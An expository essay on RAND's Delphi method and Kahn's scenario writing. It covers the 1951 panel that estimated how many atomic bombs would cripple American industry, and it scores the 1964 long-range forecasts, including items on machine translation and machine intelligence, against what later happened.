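# Delphi panels and Kahn's scenarios: RAND's forecasting methods and their use in predicting AI

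## What Delphi and scenario writing are, and why RAND wanted them

The Delphi method and scenario writing are two techniques for thinking about the future when existing data cannot settle what will happen. In a Delphi exercise, organisers question a panel of experts anonymously in several rounds, and between rounds they send the panel a summary of its answers. A scenario describes in detail a sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given situation, such as the steps by which a border incident might grow into a nuclear war. Both techniques grew out of work in the 1950s and 1960s at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, that mostly served the United States Air Force. Companies and civilian governments later adopted them, and forecasters now apply both to artificial intelligence (AI), another subject with no past cases on which to base estimates.

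### Questions without data

RAND started as a way to keep scientists working on weapons after the Second World War. General H. H. Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, had seen scientists and engineers produce radar, the proximity fuze and the atomic bomb, and he wanted that kind of invention to continue in peacetime. According to Invention & Technology's *How Rand Invented The Postwar World*, Project RAND (short for "research and development") began in December 1945 and became a separate division of the Douglas Aircraft Company the following March. It became an independent corporation in 1948, a step that INFORMS's *RAND Slideshow* credits to RAND's founder, Frank Collbohm.

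Operations research, the use of mathematics to improve decisions, had worked well in wartime on problems that recurred often. Analysts could compare hundreds of convoys or bombing raids and work out why some fared better than others. At the height of the Cold War, according to American Heritage, RAND's staff spent most of their time thinking and writing about nuclear war, where there was little data to analyze. Two atomic bombs had been dropped on cities, both in a country that could not reply in kind. Nobody had seen a war between two nuclear powers or could stage one as an experiment.

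*Delphi Process* (1968), a RAND paper by the statistician Bernice Brown, described the usual forecaster as a person who starts from a series of past facts and has some faith in the continuity of nature. That approach works for next month's sales, but not for a new kind of war or for weapons that nobody has yet built.

RAND's Norman Dalkey, one of the two people most responsible for Delphi, thought analysts handled this gap badly. In *The Delphi Method* (1969), he complained that they did their studies with whatever good data they had and left everything else to a final step of "interpretation" or to the decision-maker's wisdom. He proposed sorting the inputs to a decision by how much evidence supports them, from knowledge, which has a great deal, to speculation, which has little or none. He called everything in between opinion, which included most of what advisers provide, and described wisdom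 as "opinion with charisma." Because opinion has some basis, he argued, a better way of collecting it might yield better decisions, but anyone who uses it must accept a fair chance of being wrong.

### The argument for using expert judgement

RAND researchers were studying expert prediction before Delphi existed. In *How to train your oracle*, a history of the method, Dayé (2018) traces it to a group of RAND logicians and mathematicians who ran experiments on how well groups of experts predict. The early work includes a study by Abraham Kaplan, A. L. Skogstad and M. A. Girshick of predictions about social and technological events. Summarizing RAND's first studies, Dalkey wrote that people's short-term predictions were somewhat more likely to succeed when their estimates were precise and definite, and that people with more background knowledge, as measured by a standard achievement test, did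 slightly better. Both effects largely vanished once the researchers combined individual estimates into a group prediction. If that holds generally, a government's choice of expert matters less than whether it asks several and how it combines their answers. However, the evidence covered only short-term predictions, and RAND's hardest questions were about the longer term.

Olaf Helmer, the other main figure behind Delphi, and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher made the philosophical case in their 1959 article *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*. Helmer had taken his doctorate under Hans Reichenbach, a leading logical empiricist, but the article contradicted a doctrine of that school. Logical empiricists held that we explain an event and predict it in the same way, by deriving it from general laws and the facts of the case. Astronomy fits this view well, since the same equations explain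 the last eclipse and predict the date of the next.

Helmer and Rescher accepted that explanation and prediction must meet the same logical conditions only in the exact sciences. In the RAND edition, Helmer-Hirschberg and Rescher (1960) (RAND's catalogue gives Helmer his longer surname) counted engineering, medicine and most of the social sciences as inexact. These fields have what Helmer called quasi-laws, generalisations looser than the laws of physics. According to *Epistemology, Social Technology, and Expert Judgement*, an article on his thought, Helmer held that researchers can use quasi-laws much as physicists use natural laws, and that a good prediction, unlike a good explanation, needs no strict logical derivation. A physician, for example, may correctly predict that a patient will recover without being able to derive the prediction. The physician's judgement can then itself serve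 as evidence, and the remaining task is to collect such judgements in an orderly way. Helmer and Rescher recommended doing this through the systematic use of experts and through simulation, including games in which people play the parts of decision-makers.

The argument shows that expert judgement is admissible, but not that it is any good on a particular question. The comparison with medicine favours RAND less than it might seem to, because a physician sees many patients and learns how they fared, while strategists had no such practice with nuclear wars.

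In *Analysis of the Future*, Helmer (1967) wrote that planners without an adequate theory could either wait for one or use the intuitions of experts as systematically as possible. Even with a formal model of the economy, he pointed out, somebody has to choose the inputs, decide where the model applies and interpret the results. He gave three rules for using experts: planners should select them wisely, put them in conditions where they can do their best work, and take great care when combining several opinions into one. He admitted that the first rule is difficult to follow, because it is not obvious what makes a person an expert. Delphi was his method for combining the opinions.

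### How Delphi works

The traditional way to combine expert opinions is to put the experts round a table. Helmer objected that the person with the most supposed authority, or merely the loudest voice, carries too much weight, that people hate to abandon a view they have stated in public, and that a majority pulls others along. Dalkey's *Delphi* (1967) groups the faults of committees into three kinds, and each of the method's three features is a remedy for one of them.

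Delphi uses anonymity to counter the influence of dominant individuals. Dalkey cited studies in which the member who talked most swayed the group's opinion, though there was no significant link between that influence and competence in the problem. In a Delphi exercise, panellists answer a questionnaire separately and privately, so nobody can defer to rank. INFORMS's *Norman C. Dalkey oversees a Delphi Experiment* reproduces a photograph from RAND's archives that shows the participants sitting in separate cubicles. Anonymity should also make it easier for panellists to change their minds, because no colleague has seen their first answers.

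Controlled feedback is meant to reduce what Dalkey called noise, the irrelevant or repetitive talk that obscures the useful part of a discussion. The organisers hold several rounds of questions. Between rounds, they choose what to share with the panellists, usually a summary of the panel's answers and reasons.

The third fault is pressure to compromise. To remedy it, the organisers calculate a statistical group answer from the members' final answers, normally by taking the median, and don't ask the panel to agree. Dalkey regarded a remaining spread of opinion as the normal outcome. He later added a benefit he thought was probably more important, that every member's opinion counts in the result.

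In a typical exercise, the organisers first ask panellists for numbers, such as the dates by which certain technologies will exist. In the second round the panellists see a summary of the first and may revise their estimates. The organisers ask those whose answers lie far from the middle to give reasons, circulate the reasons, collect counter-arguments, and circulate those too before a last set of estimates. Dalkey said that he and Helmer introduced feedback between rounds in 1953, although their first exercise, on how many atomic bombs would cripple American industry, was in 1951. He considered the name "Delphi" somewhat misleading because there is little oracular about the procedure.

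Requiring only people with outlying answers to explain themselves fits poorly with the aim of removing group pressure. Helmer reported that panellists without strong convictions moved towards the median, while those who thought they had a good argument tended to keep their answers and defend them. This could be a strength if the people who move were guessing, but some may move because agreeing takes less work than writing a justification. In 1967 Dalkey wrote that social pressure, fresh thinking about the question and information from the feedback had all clearly narrowed the range of answers, but that RAND could not yet tell how much each contributed.

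### Median, interquartile range and calibration

Suppose nine experts estimate the year in which a new machine will first work, and their answers are 1972, 1974, 1975, 1978, 1980, 1984, 1990, 2000 and 2050. The median is the middle answer, 1980. The mean, which is the sum divided by nine, is about 1989 because of the one very late answer. If that expert had said 2200 instead of 2050, the mean would rise to about 2006 and the median would not change. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers, is 1975 to 1990 here, and a wide range means the panel disagrees.

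Dalkey gave a reason for trusting the median over a single expert picked at random. If the truth lies on one side of the median, every answer on the other side is at least as far from the truth as the median is, so the median does at least as well as half the panel. If the machine first works in 1988, the median is off by eight years, and six of the other eight experts are off by more. If it first works in 2060, later than anyone guessed, the median beats only the four answers below it. Dalkey called this a very weak statement. The median is a safer bet than one random expert, but the whole panel may still be badly wrong. He also noted that a group has at least as much misinformation as any one of its members, which people who praise group judgement tend to leave out.

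Simple averaging means taking the mean or median of independent answers, with no feedback. It takes far less work than a Delphi exercise, so it is the baseline against which Delphi should be judged.

Now suppose a second round narrows the interquartile range to 1977–1984 and leaves the median at 1980. This narrowing is called convergence. If the true date is 1988, the panel is no more accurate than before, and its range no longer includes 1988.

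Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance to each of ten events is well calibrated if about seven of them occur, and overconfident if only four do. Judging calibration takes many forecasts whose outcomes are known, so it can't be done from a single prediction about a distant year. An interquartile range measures how far the panellists differ from one another. It is easy to mistake for a probability, but nothing in the procedure guarantees an even chance that the truth lies inside it.

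### Scenarios

Herman Kahn, a physicist who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, developed scenario writing into a distinct method and took it with him when he left to co-found the Hudson Institute, a policy research organisation, in 1961. The author of a scenario picks a starting point and works out who might do what next, and why, until the story reaches the situation of interest. Unlike Delphi, the method uses no panel and produces no median. In the encyclopedia entry *Delphi Method*, McKiernan assigns expert panels to upheavals that change the structure of a situation, so that past probabilities no longer apply, and scenarios to events that people can imagine but not predict.

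### Predicting, agreeing and widening the view

People who use these methods may claim that the methods predict the future, bring a group to agreement, or widen the range of possibilities people consider. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others.

A claim to predict is the easiest to test, because one can eventually compare the forecast with what happened. Dalkey reported in 1967 that, on questions whose answers researchers could look up, opinions usually converged and the median moved towards the truth more often than not. For long-range questions, he wrote, "all we can say is that opinions do converge during the exercise." Much of Delphi's reputation as a forecasting tool depends on the assumption that the median tends to move towards the truth on these questions too.

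Many later users have made agreement the aim of Delphi, though on Dalkey's account it was not the original one. INFORMS describes the method as a way to establish consensus within a group. *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method* (2023) defines it as a process in which organisers explore whether consensus exists among experts, and continue until they find consensus or stability or reach a set number of rounds. *Ideometrics* (2025) describes a tool for military and technological forecasting that became widely used for finding consensus, including on priorities for health research. Consensus is a reasonable goal when a question has no true answer, as when a committee must rank projects, but readers may take agreement as a sign of accuracy. Dalkey noticed early on that groups accepted Delphi results more readily than the outcome of a discussion, and that the systematic procedure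 gave the results an air of objectivity "that may or may not be spurious".

People mostly claim that scenarios, rather than Delphi, widen the view, but both founders of Delphi made a version of this claim too. Helmer thought that when a panel split into two camps around different values, perhaps because they relied on different data, the exercise had still done its job if it made each side's reasoning clear. Dalkey said that one of the most valuable by-products of the exercise on strategic bombing was the outline of a model, which researchers later worked out in detail. Such claims are hard to refute, because a scenario meant only to make readers think has not failed if it never comes true. But its author can then hardly take credit for foresight if part of it does come true. The fair test is whether anyone decided differently because of the exercise, and in 1967 Dalkey knew of no case of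 anyone explicitly using Delphi to support a specific policy decision.

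## The 1951 estimate of how many atomic bombs would cripple American industry

In the first Delphi exercise, in 1951, Dalkey and Helmer asked seven specialists to estimate, as a Soviet planner would, how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American industry. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb only two years earlier. If fifty bombs were enough, the United States might be in danger within a few years, but if it took thousands, the Air Force had much longer to prepare.

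### The question and the panel

*Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, on the German technology site heise online, gives the best-known figures. The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability (how well structures withstand attack), a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. They were to assume bombs of 20 kilotons, roughly the size of those dropped on Japan. The economists' expertise was relevant because the damage to an economy depends on which factories the others can't do without, as well as on blast.

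The panellists estimated what a Soviet attack would require if it came. Nobody asked them whether or when it would come, so this was not a forecast in the ordinary sense. Later accounts sometimes blur this distinction. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, a review article, says that RAND asked military experts about the "probability, frequency and intensity" of a Soviet attack and repeated the process until they reached consensus. According to heise, however, the question was about the number of bombs, none of the seven panellists was a military officer by profession, and the highest final answer was still more than twice the lowest.

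The number of bombs depends on how much damage they are meant to do, and accounts of the exercise describe this loosely. In one place heise says the bombs would do irreparable damage to the United States, and in another that they would destroy it. Stopping arms production for a year would presumably take far fewer bombs than either. If the panellists read the question differently at first, some of their disagreement was about what it meant. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), a critique that RAND itself published, describes vague questions as a common fault in Delphi studies and lists the ambiguous results among the method's main defects.

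### From a hundredfold spread to a twofold one

In the first round, the panellists' estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, a ratio of 100 to 1. After further questionnaires, they ranged from 167 to 360, a ratio of about 2.2 to 1. The heise online article once gives the upper figure as 367, but this is probably an error, since its headline and its account of the rounds both give 360.

If all seven panellists stayed to the end, whoever said 5,000 cut that estimate by a factor of nearly 14 or more, and whoever said 50 more than tripled theirs. Every final answer was below 500, the midpoint of the first range in terms of ratios (ten times the lowest answer and a tenth of the highest). The people with high estimates moved further, perhaps because the low estimates came with better arguments, or perhaps because most of the panel had started low and the 5,000 was one person's outlying guess.

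Both ranges cover the whole panel. Many later Delphi reports give only the interquartile range, and Sackman asked whether this misleads readers by hiding how widely the answers varied. In a panel of seven, the interquartile range leaves out roughly the top and bottom answers, so it would have made the first round look much less divided than it was.

In a panel this small, a few members can also determine the median. The median of seven answers is the fourth highest, so if the four economists had given the same figure, it would have been the group's answer whatever the other three thought.

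### Why the answers may have drawn together

The number of bombs needed is the product of several other estimates, so small disagreements about each can produce a large disagreement about the total. Of two imaginary panellists, the first thinks an attacker must wreck 50 plants, that one bomb will wreck each, and that every bomber will get through, which requires 50 bombs. The second thinks there are 250 essential plants, that each needs four bombs, and that only one bomber in five will arrive, which requires 5,000. They differ by a factor of five on the plants, four on the bombs per plant and five on the bombers, so their totals differ by a factor of 100.

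Now suppose the organisers pass round the vulnerability specialist's view that a plant needs two bombs, and another panellist's view that half the bombers will arrive. If both people accept these figures, the first now estimates 200 bombs and the second 1,000. The ratio between their estimates has dropped from 100 to 5, even though they disagree about the number of plants as much as before.

If something like this happened in 1951, much of the narrowing was a real gain, because the experts were pooling different knowledge. This is plausible given their mix of professions, and it fits Dalkey's later remark that the exercise on strategic bombing had produced the outline of a model. But if the vulnerability specialist was wrong about the damage one bomb would do, all seven answers would be wrong in the same direction, and the final range would be just as narrow.

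The less flattering explanation is that people moved towards the middle because they had seen where it was. Major Gerald Eisbernd of the Air Command and Staff College reviewed RAND's later experiments in a 1974 study, *The Use of the Delphi Method Within the Defense Department*. By his summary, panellists' revised answers moved towards both the true answer and the previous median, but more strongly towards the median. He concluded that narrowing in later rounds suggests more accuracy than the results warrant. Sackman was harsher and wrote of "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". Both men were judging Delphi in general, so their criticisms apply to the 1951 panel only insofar as its members behaved as later panels did.

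The 1951 panel's estimates probably narrowed to some extent because the experts answered in repeated rounds. Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that, in most cases, a wide first-round spread shrank steadily over the following rounds. If panels usually narrow, narrowing is weak evidence that this one had learned anything. I would put more weight on the reasons panellists gave for changing their estimates, which heise's account leaves out.

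The seven panellists also stopped being independent after the first round, so their final answers are not seven separate pieces of evidence. Only their first answers could be, and those disagreed by a factor of 100. Even the first answers may not have been independent, because four of the panellists came from one profession and may well have shared the same data and assumptions. Anonymity does not solve this problem. Eisbernd pointed out that it hides who gave which answer, but panellists may still know who else is on the panel.

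### What the organisers control

The organisers can also affect the result, because they choose what to feed back. Helmer ran a demonstration at a technology and management conference in 1967, and Eisbernd reproduced its results round by round. Helmer started with 100 volunteers and kept the 23 who rated themselves most expert. One question was when nuclear fusion power would become commercially competitive with hydroelectric power.

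| Round | Median | Interquartile range | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1990 | 1979–2005 | 26 years |
| 2 | 1985 | 1977–2025 | 48 years |
| 3 | 1985 | 1980–2030 | 50 years |
| 4 | 1990 | 1985–2030 | 45 years |

This panel became more divided after seeing its first answers, and its median was the same after four rounds as at the start. So feedback does not always make a panel converge, which counts slightly in favour of the 1951 result. The demonstration also had the fault that Sackman complained of. Eisbernd noticed that the question combined two, when fusion power would be possible and when it would be competitive, and that some panellists seemed to have confused fusion with fission.

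Much depends on the person who edits the panellists' written reasons. One panellist argued that containing a fusion reaction efficiently seemed "completely out of the question". Another replied in the next round that this was like saying airplanes would never fly. Eisbernd thought the organisers should have removed the first argument because it was speculative and perhaps emotional. But fusion was not competitive with hydroelectric power in 1990, or for decades afterwards, so the pessimist was much closer to the truth than the median was. An organiser who followed Eisbernd's advice would have deleted one of the better arguments.

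Similarly, an organiser who thinks an estimate of 5,000 bombs is absurd may summarise the case for it in a way that makes it sound absurd. Eisbernd accepted that controlled feedback is only as good as the organiser's skill and impartiality, and Sackman asked whether directors encourage conformity or dissent as the rounds go on. Panellists would find it hard to notice a slanted summary, since they see only what the organisers send them.

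### A secret report and its public version

RAND issued the results in November 1951 as *The Use of Experts for the Estimation of Bombing Requirements*. According to heise, the report was top secret for ten years and an abridged version appeared in 1962. That version is *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts*, which RAND describes as an "unrestricted abridgement and revision" of a report on an experiment in a series known internally as "Project Delphi", a name Eisbernd attributes to the philosopher Abraham Kaplan. The heise article wrongly gives its title as *The Systematic Use of Expert Judgment in Operations Research*, which RAND's catalogue lists as a separate work about operations research as an inexact science.

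The version the public read in 1962 was a revision of the 1951 report. RAND had changed the text as well as cutting secrets from it.

The paper reached a wider audience the following year in the journal *Management Science*, and *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method* counts it as the first peer-reviewed article on Delphi. Other researchers therefore could not examine the founding experiment until more than a decade after it took place.

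Sources differ slightly on when Delphi was invented, with Sackman putting it in the late 1940s and Dayé in the early 1950s. Dalkey dated the first feedback to 1953, which doesn't fit if the 1951 panel had already narrowed its answers over several rounds. The journal abstract presents the experiment as an application of a method that includes "controlled opinion feedback", so Dalkey's date is probably a mistake, though the 1951 panel may have received a cruder kind of feedback than later ones.

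Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, said they had devised the method to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". This seems to conflict with Dalkey's later insistence that a Delphi panel need not agree. He may have used "consensus" to mean only the group's combined answer, but later users understandably took agreement to be the goal.

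"Reliable" is ambiguous too. It can mean that another panel would give the same answer, or that the answer is right. To test the first, RAND would have needed a second panel working on the same question. Something like this happened with Helmer's fusion question, which 23 RAND employees answered in a trial run. Their median was 1990, the same as the conference panel's, and both were wrong.

The organisers mostly made modest claims. They called the exercise an experiment, and Dalkey admitted in 1967 that RAND could not yet say how much each cause of convergence contributed. The two ranges from 1951 are not enough to work this out.

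### How the services received it, and what nobody could check

According to heise, the Navy, which flew its aircraft from carriers, rejected the report, while the Air Force, which had the long-range bombers, welcomed it. The finding that a few hundred bombs could ruin a great industrial power suited the Air Force, whose job was to deliver them, so neither reaction is strong evidence for or against the estimate.

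The same article says that the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter based his influential 1958 paper *The Delicate Balance of Terror* on the study. I doubt the connection was so direct, because the article offers no evidence for it and Dalkey, writing nine years later, knew of no explicit policy use of Delphi.

The weapons also changed quickly. In November 1952, a year after the report, the United States tested a hydrogen device about 500 times as powerful as the bombs in the question. By the time outsiders could read about the experiment, its estimate in 20-kiloton bombs was mostly of historical interest, and people took the method from it instead.

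In principle, engineers could compare the assumed damage from one bomb with test results, and economists could study how bombed industries had recovered in the Second World War. Sackman held that the accuracy of any Delphi estimate is suspect until someone links the questions to an outside standard that can be verified independently. For the total number of bombs, the only such standard was a nuclear attack on the United States. No attack happened, so nobody knows whether the true number was between 167 and 360, or closer to one panellist's first answer of 50 or another's of 5,000.

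## RAND's 1964 long-range forecast and what became of its predictions

RAND first used Delphi for long-range forecasting twelve years after the 1951 bomb estimate. Only a nuclear war could have tested that estimate, but RAND asked the new panels for dates, most of which have now passed. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) described an attempt to look ten to fifty years ahead. T. J. Gordon was a consultant to RAND, and Olaf Helmer had helped to run the 1951 exercise. They did not claim that the predictions were reliable, and they accepted that a panel can date only things it can already imagine.

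### Six panels and four questionnaires

Gordon and Helmer set up a panel for each of six subjects: scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half worked for RAND, 35 as staff and 7 as consultants. The respondents included 20 engineers and 17 physical scientists but only 9 social scientists. Among those from outside RAND were the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Gordon and Helmer gave no criteria for who counted as an expert, and they later listed better selection of experts among the improvements Delphi needed.

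Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart, and on average 14 or 15 people answered each one, though often not the same people. Some panellists dropped out, others joined after the first round, and several joined a second panel by volunteering answers to its questions. The published counts imply that the automation panel had 26 members, of whom four answered every questionnaire and eleven answered only one. When a panel changes this much, its range of answers can narrow because dissenters have left, even if nobody has changed their mind.

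### How opinions became dates

The organisers first asked the science panel to name inventions that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, and condensed the replies into 49 items. In the next round, each panellist divided 100 percentage points among a series of periods, according to how likely they thought the item was to arrive in each. From this the organisers worked out the year by which the panellist gave the item a 50 per cent chance of existing. For someone who gave 30 per cent to the years before 1980 and 20 per cent to the 1980s, that year was 1990. The panel's forecast was the median of these years, with their interquartile range.

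The organisers saw a reasonable consensus on 10 of the 49 items, so in the third round they announced it and asked only for objections. At their own discretion, they pursued 17 of the other 39 and dropped the rest. They also reworded questions that seemed ambiguous. One item was originally the popular use of "personality control drugs", with a median forecast of 2050. The organisers changed it to the widespread and socially accepted use of nonnarcotic drugs, other than alcohol, to produce specific changes in personality, and the median moved to 2000 in the third round. Gordon and Helmer suspected that the sharper wording had helped to narrow the answers, but they were less sure that it explained this 50-year shift, since the panel's membership had also changed. In the last round, the median moved to 1983.

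For questions that the panels answered more than once, the final interquartile range was typically five-eighths as wide as the first. The organisers also noticed that the number of years between the quartiles was, on average, about equal to the number of years until the median date. For example, an event with a median date of 2000, 36 years after the 1964 forecast, would typically have quartiles of 1988 and 2024.

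### World population through the rounds

Brown, who had helped to analyse the responses, later used the question about world population in 2000 to show how a Delphi panel works. Her version is slightly simplified, but it adds a step that Gordon and Helmer had only proposed, in which panellists rate their own competence from 1 to 4 when they give their first estimate. In the second round, panellists with low estimates cited birth control, growing prosperity, education in poorer countries, and deaths from war and disease. Those with high estimates expected medical advances, better farming and slow acceptance of birth control.

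By the third round, in which panellists criticised these reasons, the panel had broken the problem into birth and death rates. It expected the world's birth rate to fall from 36 per thousand people to between 15 and 26, and the death rate from 19 to between 10 and 17.

The panel's median forecast for world population in 2000 was about 5.1 billion, but the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. The panel also expected 4.3 billion people in 1984, when there were about 4.8 billion, and 8 billion by 2100, a level the world passed in 2022. Much of the error came from overestimating death rates. The actual rate in 2000 was below 9 per thousand, already lower than the bottom of the range the panel forecast for 2050.

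Simply extrapolating past growth would have given a better forecast. The starting rates imply growth of 17 people per thousand a year, and at that pace a population of 3.1 billion in 1963 would have reached about 5.8 billion in 2000. Gordon and Helmer knew that their panel's forecast was well below any extrapolation of past growth. They wondered whether the panel would have stayed so optimistic after another round or two of examining its reasons, particularly about food and birth control. The panel's reasoning probably did lead it to a worse answer here, though extrapolation might have failed on another question.

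### What the automation panel expected of machines

The automation panel listed 25 developments in order of their median predicted dates. It placed an automatic language translator with "correct grammar" between full tracking of all air traffic (1974) and widespread use of automatic decision-making in management (1979). The science panel forecast "automated language translators" separately and expected them slightly sooner.

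In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged machine translation to be slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and American funding for it collapsed, but the European Commission was using a translation program, Systran, by the late 1970s. If the forecast meant a working translator that some organisation used, the science panel's date was only a few years too early. Programs came close to correct grammar in ordinary prose only after developers adopted neural networks in the 2010s, so by that standard the automation panel's date was roughly forty years too early.

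The panel also predicted that office work would be automated between 1974 and 1979, to the point of displacing 25 per cent of the then-current work force. Computers took over much payroll and billing work in the 1970s, but the number of clerical workers in the United States kept rising. On the plain reading, the forecast was wrong. But "displacement" could include people who moved to other jobs, or the 25 per cent could refer only to office staff. The forecast also doesn't specify a country.

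The item closest to present arguments about AI began as a question about when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth. The panel's upper quartile was "never". The organisers then asked instead when a machine would be available that "comprehends" standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median answer was 1995, with an interquartile range of 1985–2025. For the last round, they explained that "comprehends" meant only the ability to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median became 1990 and the range 1984–2000.

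Gordon and Helmer presented this as a success for careful wording. However, scoring well on a test is a much smaller achievement than outranking humanity, so much of the apparent convergence came from changing the question. The number of completed questionnaires also rose from 10 to 15 to 19 over these rounds. The final range was 16 years wide for an event 27 years away, when a typical range would have been about 27 years wide.

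No machine could score above 150 on an IQ test in 1990, the median forecast, or in 2000, the upper quartile. Programs that answer a wide variety of printed questions, including some with diagrams, arrived in the early 2020s. Whether any has scored above 150 is debatable, because developers train these programs on text that includes test questions and answers, and because ordinary tests are poor at measuring a score that only about one person in 2,300 reaches on the usual scale. The forecast's final wording did not require a machine to understand the questions, so whether these programs understand them does not affect whether the forecast has been met.

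The panel was more pessimistic about jobs. Almost all its members thought unemployment from automation was a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval. The majority, however, believed that countermeasures such as retraining and new kinds of employment would prevent the worst. One respondent disagreed and wrote that the level of technology had no relation to the level of employment. The number of people employed in the United States about doubled between 1964 and 2000, so the dissenter was closer to the truth about total employment than the panel.

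### Scoring nineteen events

Gordon and Helmer showed most of their results on charts, but they also gave numerical medians and quartiles for 19 events whose median dates have now passed. The table compares these forecasts with what happened. The verdicts are this report's own, based on the general historical record, and no independent judges have checked them. "Arguable" means that the wording would let a fair reader decide either way.

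| Event | Median | Interquartile range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmanned craft able to inspect and destroy satellites | 1967 | 1967–1970 | Yes: Soviet test in 1968 |
| Global satellite communications | 1968 | 1967–1970 | Yes: Intelsat, 1969 |
| Manned inspection of satellites in orbit | 1970 | 1970–1974 | Arguable: a Gemini astronaut visited a target vehicle in 1966 |
| Oral contraceptive or other simple, cheap birth control | 1970 | 1970–1983 | Yes: on sale in the US from 1960 |
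| New synthetic materials for ultra-light construction | 1971 | 1970–1978 | Yes: Kevlar and carbon fibre |
| Tracking of all aircraft by air traffic control | 1974 | 1970–1977 | No: many small aircraft remain outside it |
| Reliable weather forecasts | 1975 | 1972–1988 | Arguable: no standard of reliability |
| Widespread automatic decisions in management and national planning | 1979 | 1977–1997 | Arguable: common for stock control, not for national planning |
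| Accepted use of personality-changing drugs | 1983 | 1980–2000 | Arguable: depends on whether antidepressants count |
| Controlled thermonuclear power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No |
| Regional weather control at acceptable cost | 1990 | 1987–2000 | No |
| Machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | No: decades late at best |
| Making rocket propellants on the Moon | 1990 | 1980–2020 | No |
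| General immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases | 1994 | 1983–2000 | No |
| Correcting some hereditary defects by modifying genes | 2000 | 1990–2010 | Yes: first clear success of gene therapy reported in 2000 |
| Commercial ballistic transport around the globe | 2000 | 1985–never | No |
| Direct link between brain and computer that extends intelligence | 2010 | 1985–2600 | No: implants restore lost abilities |
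| Breeding intelligent animals for low-grade labour | 2020 | 2020–never | No |
| International guarantee of economic minima, paid for by automation | 2024 | 2018–2100 | No |

Five events happened by the panel's upper-quartile date, ten did not, and four are arguable. Four of the five successes had median dates no more than eight years ahead, and one of those, the contraceptive pill, was on sale before the study began. The gene-therapy forecast is the only clear success with a later median date. The sample isn't random, because Gordon and Helmer cited many of these figures to illustrate possible military uses.

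A median date implies only even odds, so many events should come later. The panellists' more confident dates are a better test. Several panels also gave the year by which they were 90 per cent sure of an event, which was typically 1.8 times as far away as the fifty-fifty year. Applying that ratio from 1963 gives about 2004 for fusion power, 2012 for the IQ machine and 2019 for general immunisation. Of the 15 events with a clear verdict, ten have passed their implied 90 per cent date, and only four of those had happened by then. If the panels had been well calibrated, about nine would have. The dates are approximate, but the shortfall is too large for rounding to explain.

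The space forecasts failed together, which suggests that the panel shared an assumption. It expected a permanent lunar base and manned flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, and a landing on Mars by 2000. Its ranges for events in the next 15 years were remarkably narrow, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the firm timetable of the space programme. But that timetable depended on politicians continuing to fund it, so agreement among space specialists did not make the forecasts reliable. The last crew left the Moon in 1972, and the United States cancelled its nuclear rocket programme soon afterwards.

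The war panel's forecast is the hardest to score. Its median estimate was a 20 per cent chance of another major war within 25 years. No such war came, at least if "major" means between the great powers, but a single 20 per cent forecast is consistent with either outcome. One panellist raised a deeper problem, that publishing a forecast could change the event. Gordon and Helmer answered with algebra. Let *f(x)* be the chance of the event if someone announces that the chance is *x*. A forecast is consistent if *f(x)* = *x*. Suppose that war has a 30 per cent chance if no forecast is announced, and that every ten points announced frighten governments into reducing that chance by five points, so that *f(x)* = 0.3 − 0.5*x*. Announcing 20 per cent then makes the chance 20 per cent, and the forecast is correct. A forecaster can therefore allow for the effect of the announcement, but only by knowing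 how people will react to it, which may be harder to judge than the event itself.

Later accounts of the results also tended to leave out the panellists' doubts. Helmer (1967), in *Prospects of Technological Progress*, a paper for a conference in Tokyo, presented many of the same developments as features of the year 2000. He called a permanent Moon colony "virtually certain" and six other developments very probable: competitive fusion power, regional weather control, large-scale ocean mining, artificial life in a test tube, immunisation against all bacterial and viral diseases, and highly intelligent machines that would collaborate with scientists. None of the six had clearly happened by 2000. A policy-maker who read only this paper would not have known that the 1964 panels had mostly given even odds by dates in the 1980s and 1990s, and had disagreed widely.

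### Companies, governments and national surveys

Businesses quickly took up the method, often in a looser form. Brown described a study at TRW, an American engineering company, in which 27 technologists listed technical events likely to affect its products over the next twenty years. The organisers collected the lists by post, compiled them and sent them back for each person to edit in his own field. This produced a catalogue of about 400 dated events for the company's planners. In a 1966 education study at the University of California, Los Angeles, Helmer and his colleagues used Delphi to ask about priorities. The panel judged nearly a hundred proposed innovations and then had to divide an imaginary ten billion dollars among them, which even experienced decision-makers found difficult. Later events cannot prove such a panel wrong, because its answers are preferences.

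Helmer also helped found the Institute for the Future, where Gordon joined him. Its publications include Gordon's study for DuPont of possible changes in employee benefits, with a separate Delphi volume. The institute also worked for the state of Connecticut, AT&T and Chase Manhattan, though not every project used a panel. One paper compared the 1964 Delphi forecasts with a set made in 1969. Such a comparison can show whether expert opinion changed, but not which set is more accurate.

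For the US Central Intelligence Agency's *A Delphi Examination of Future Soviet Strategic Military Objectives* (1971), agency employees from various backgrounds estimated how much priority the Soviet Union would give to improving different military capabilities over the next 5 to 15 years. The organisers arranged 43 specific objectives as a tree, with broad missions at the top, so that panellists compared only a few alternatives at a time. Defence against ballistic missiles, early warning and the ability to destroy submarines ranked near the top in almost every version of the ranking. Civil defence shelters and evacuation ranked last.

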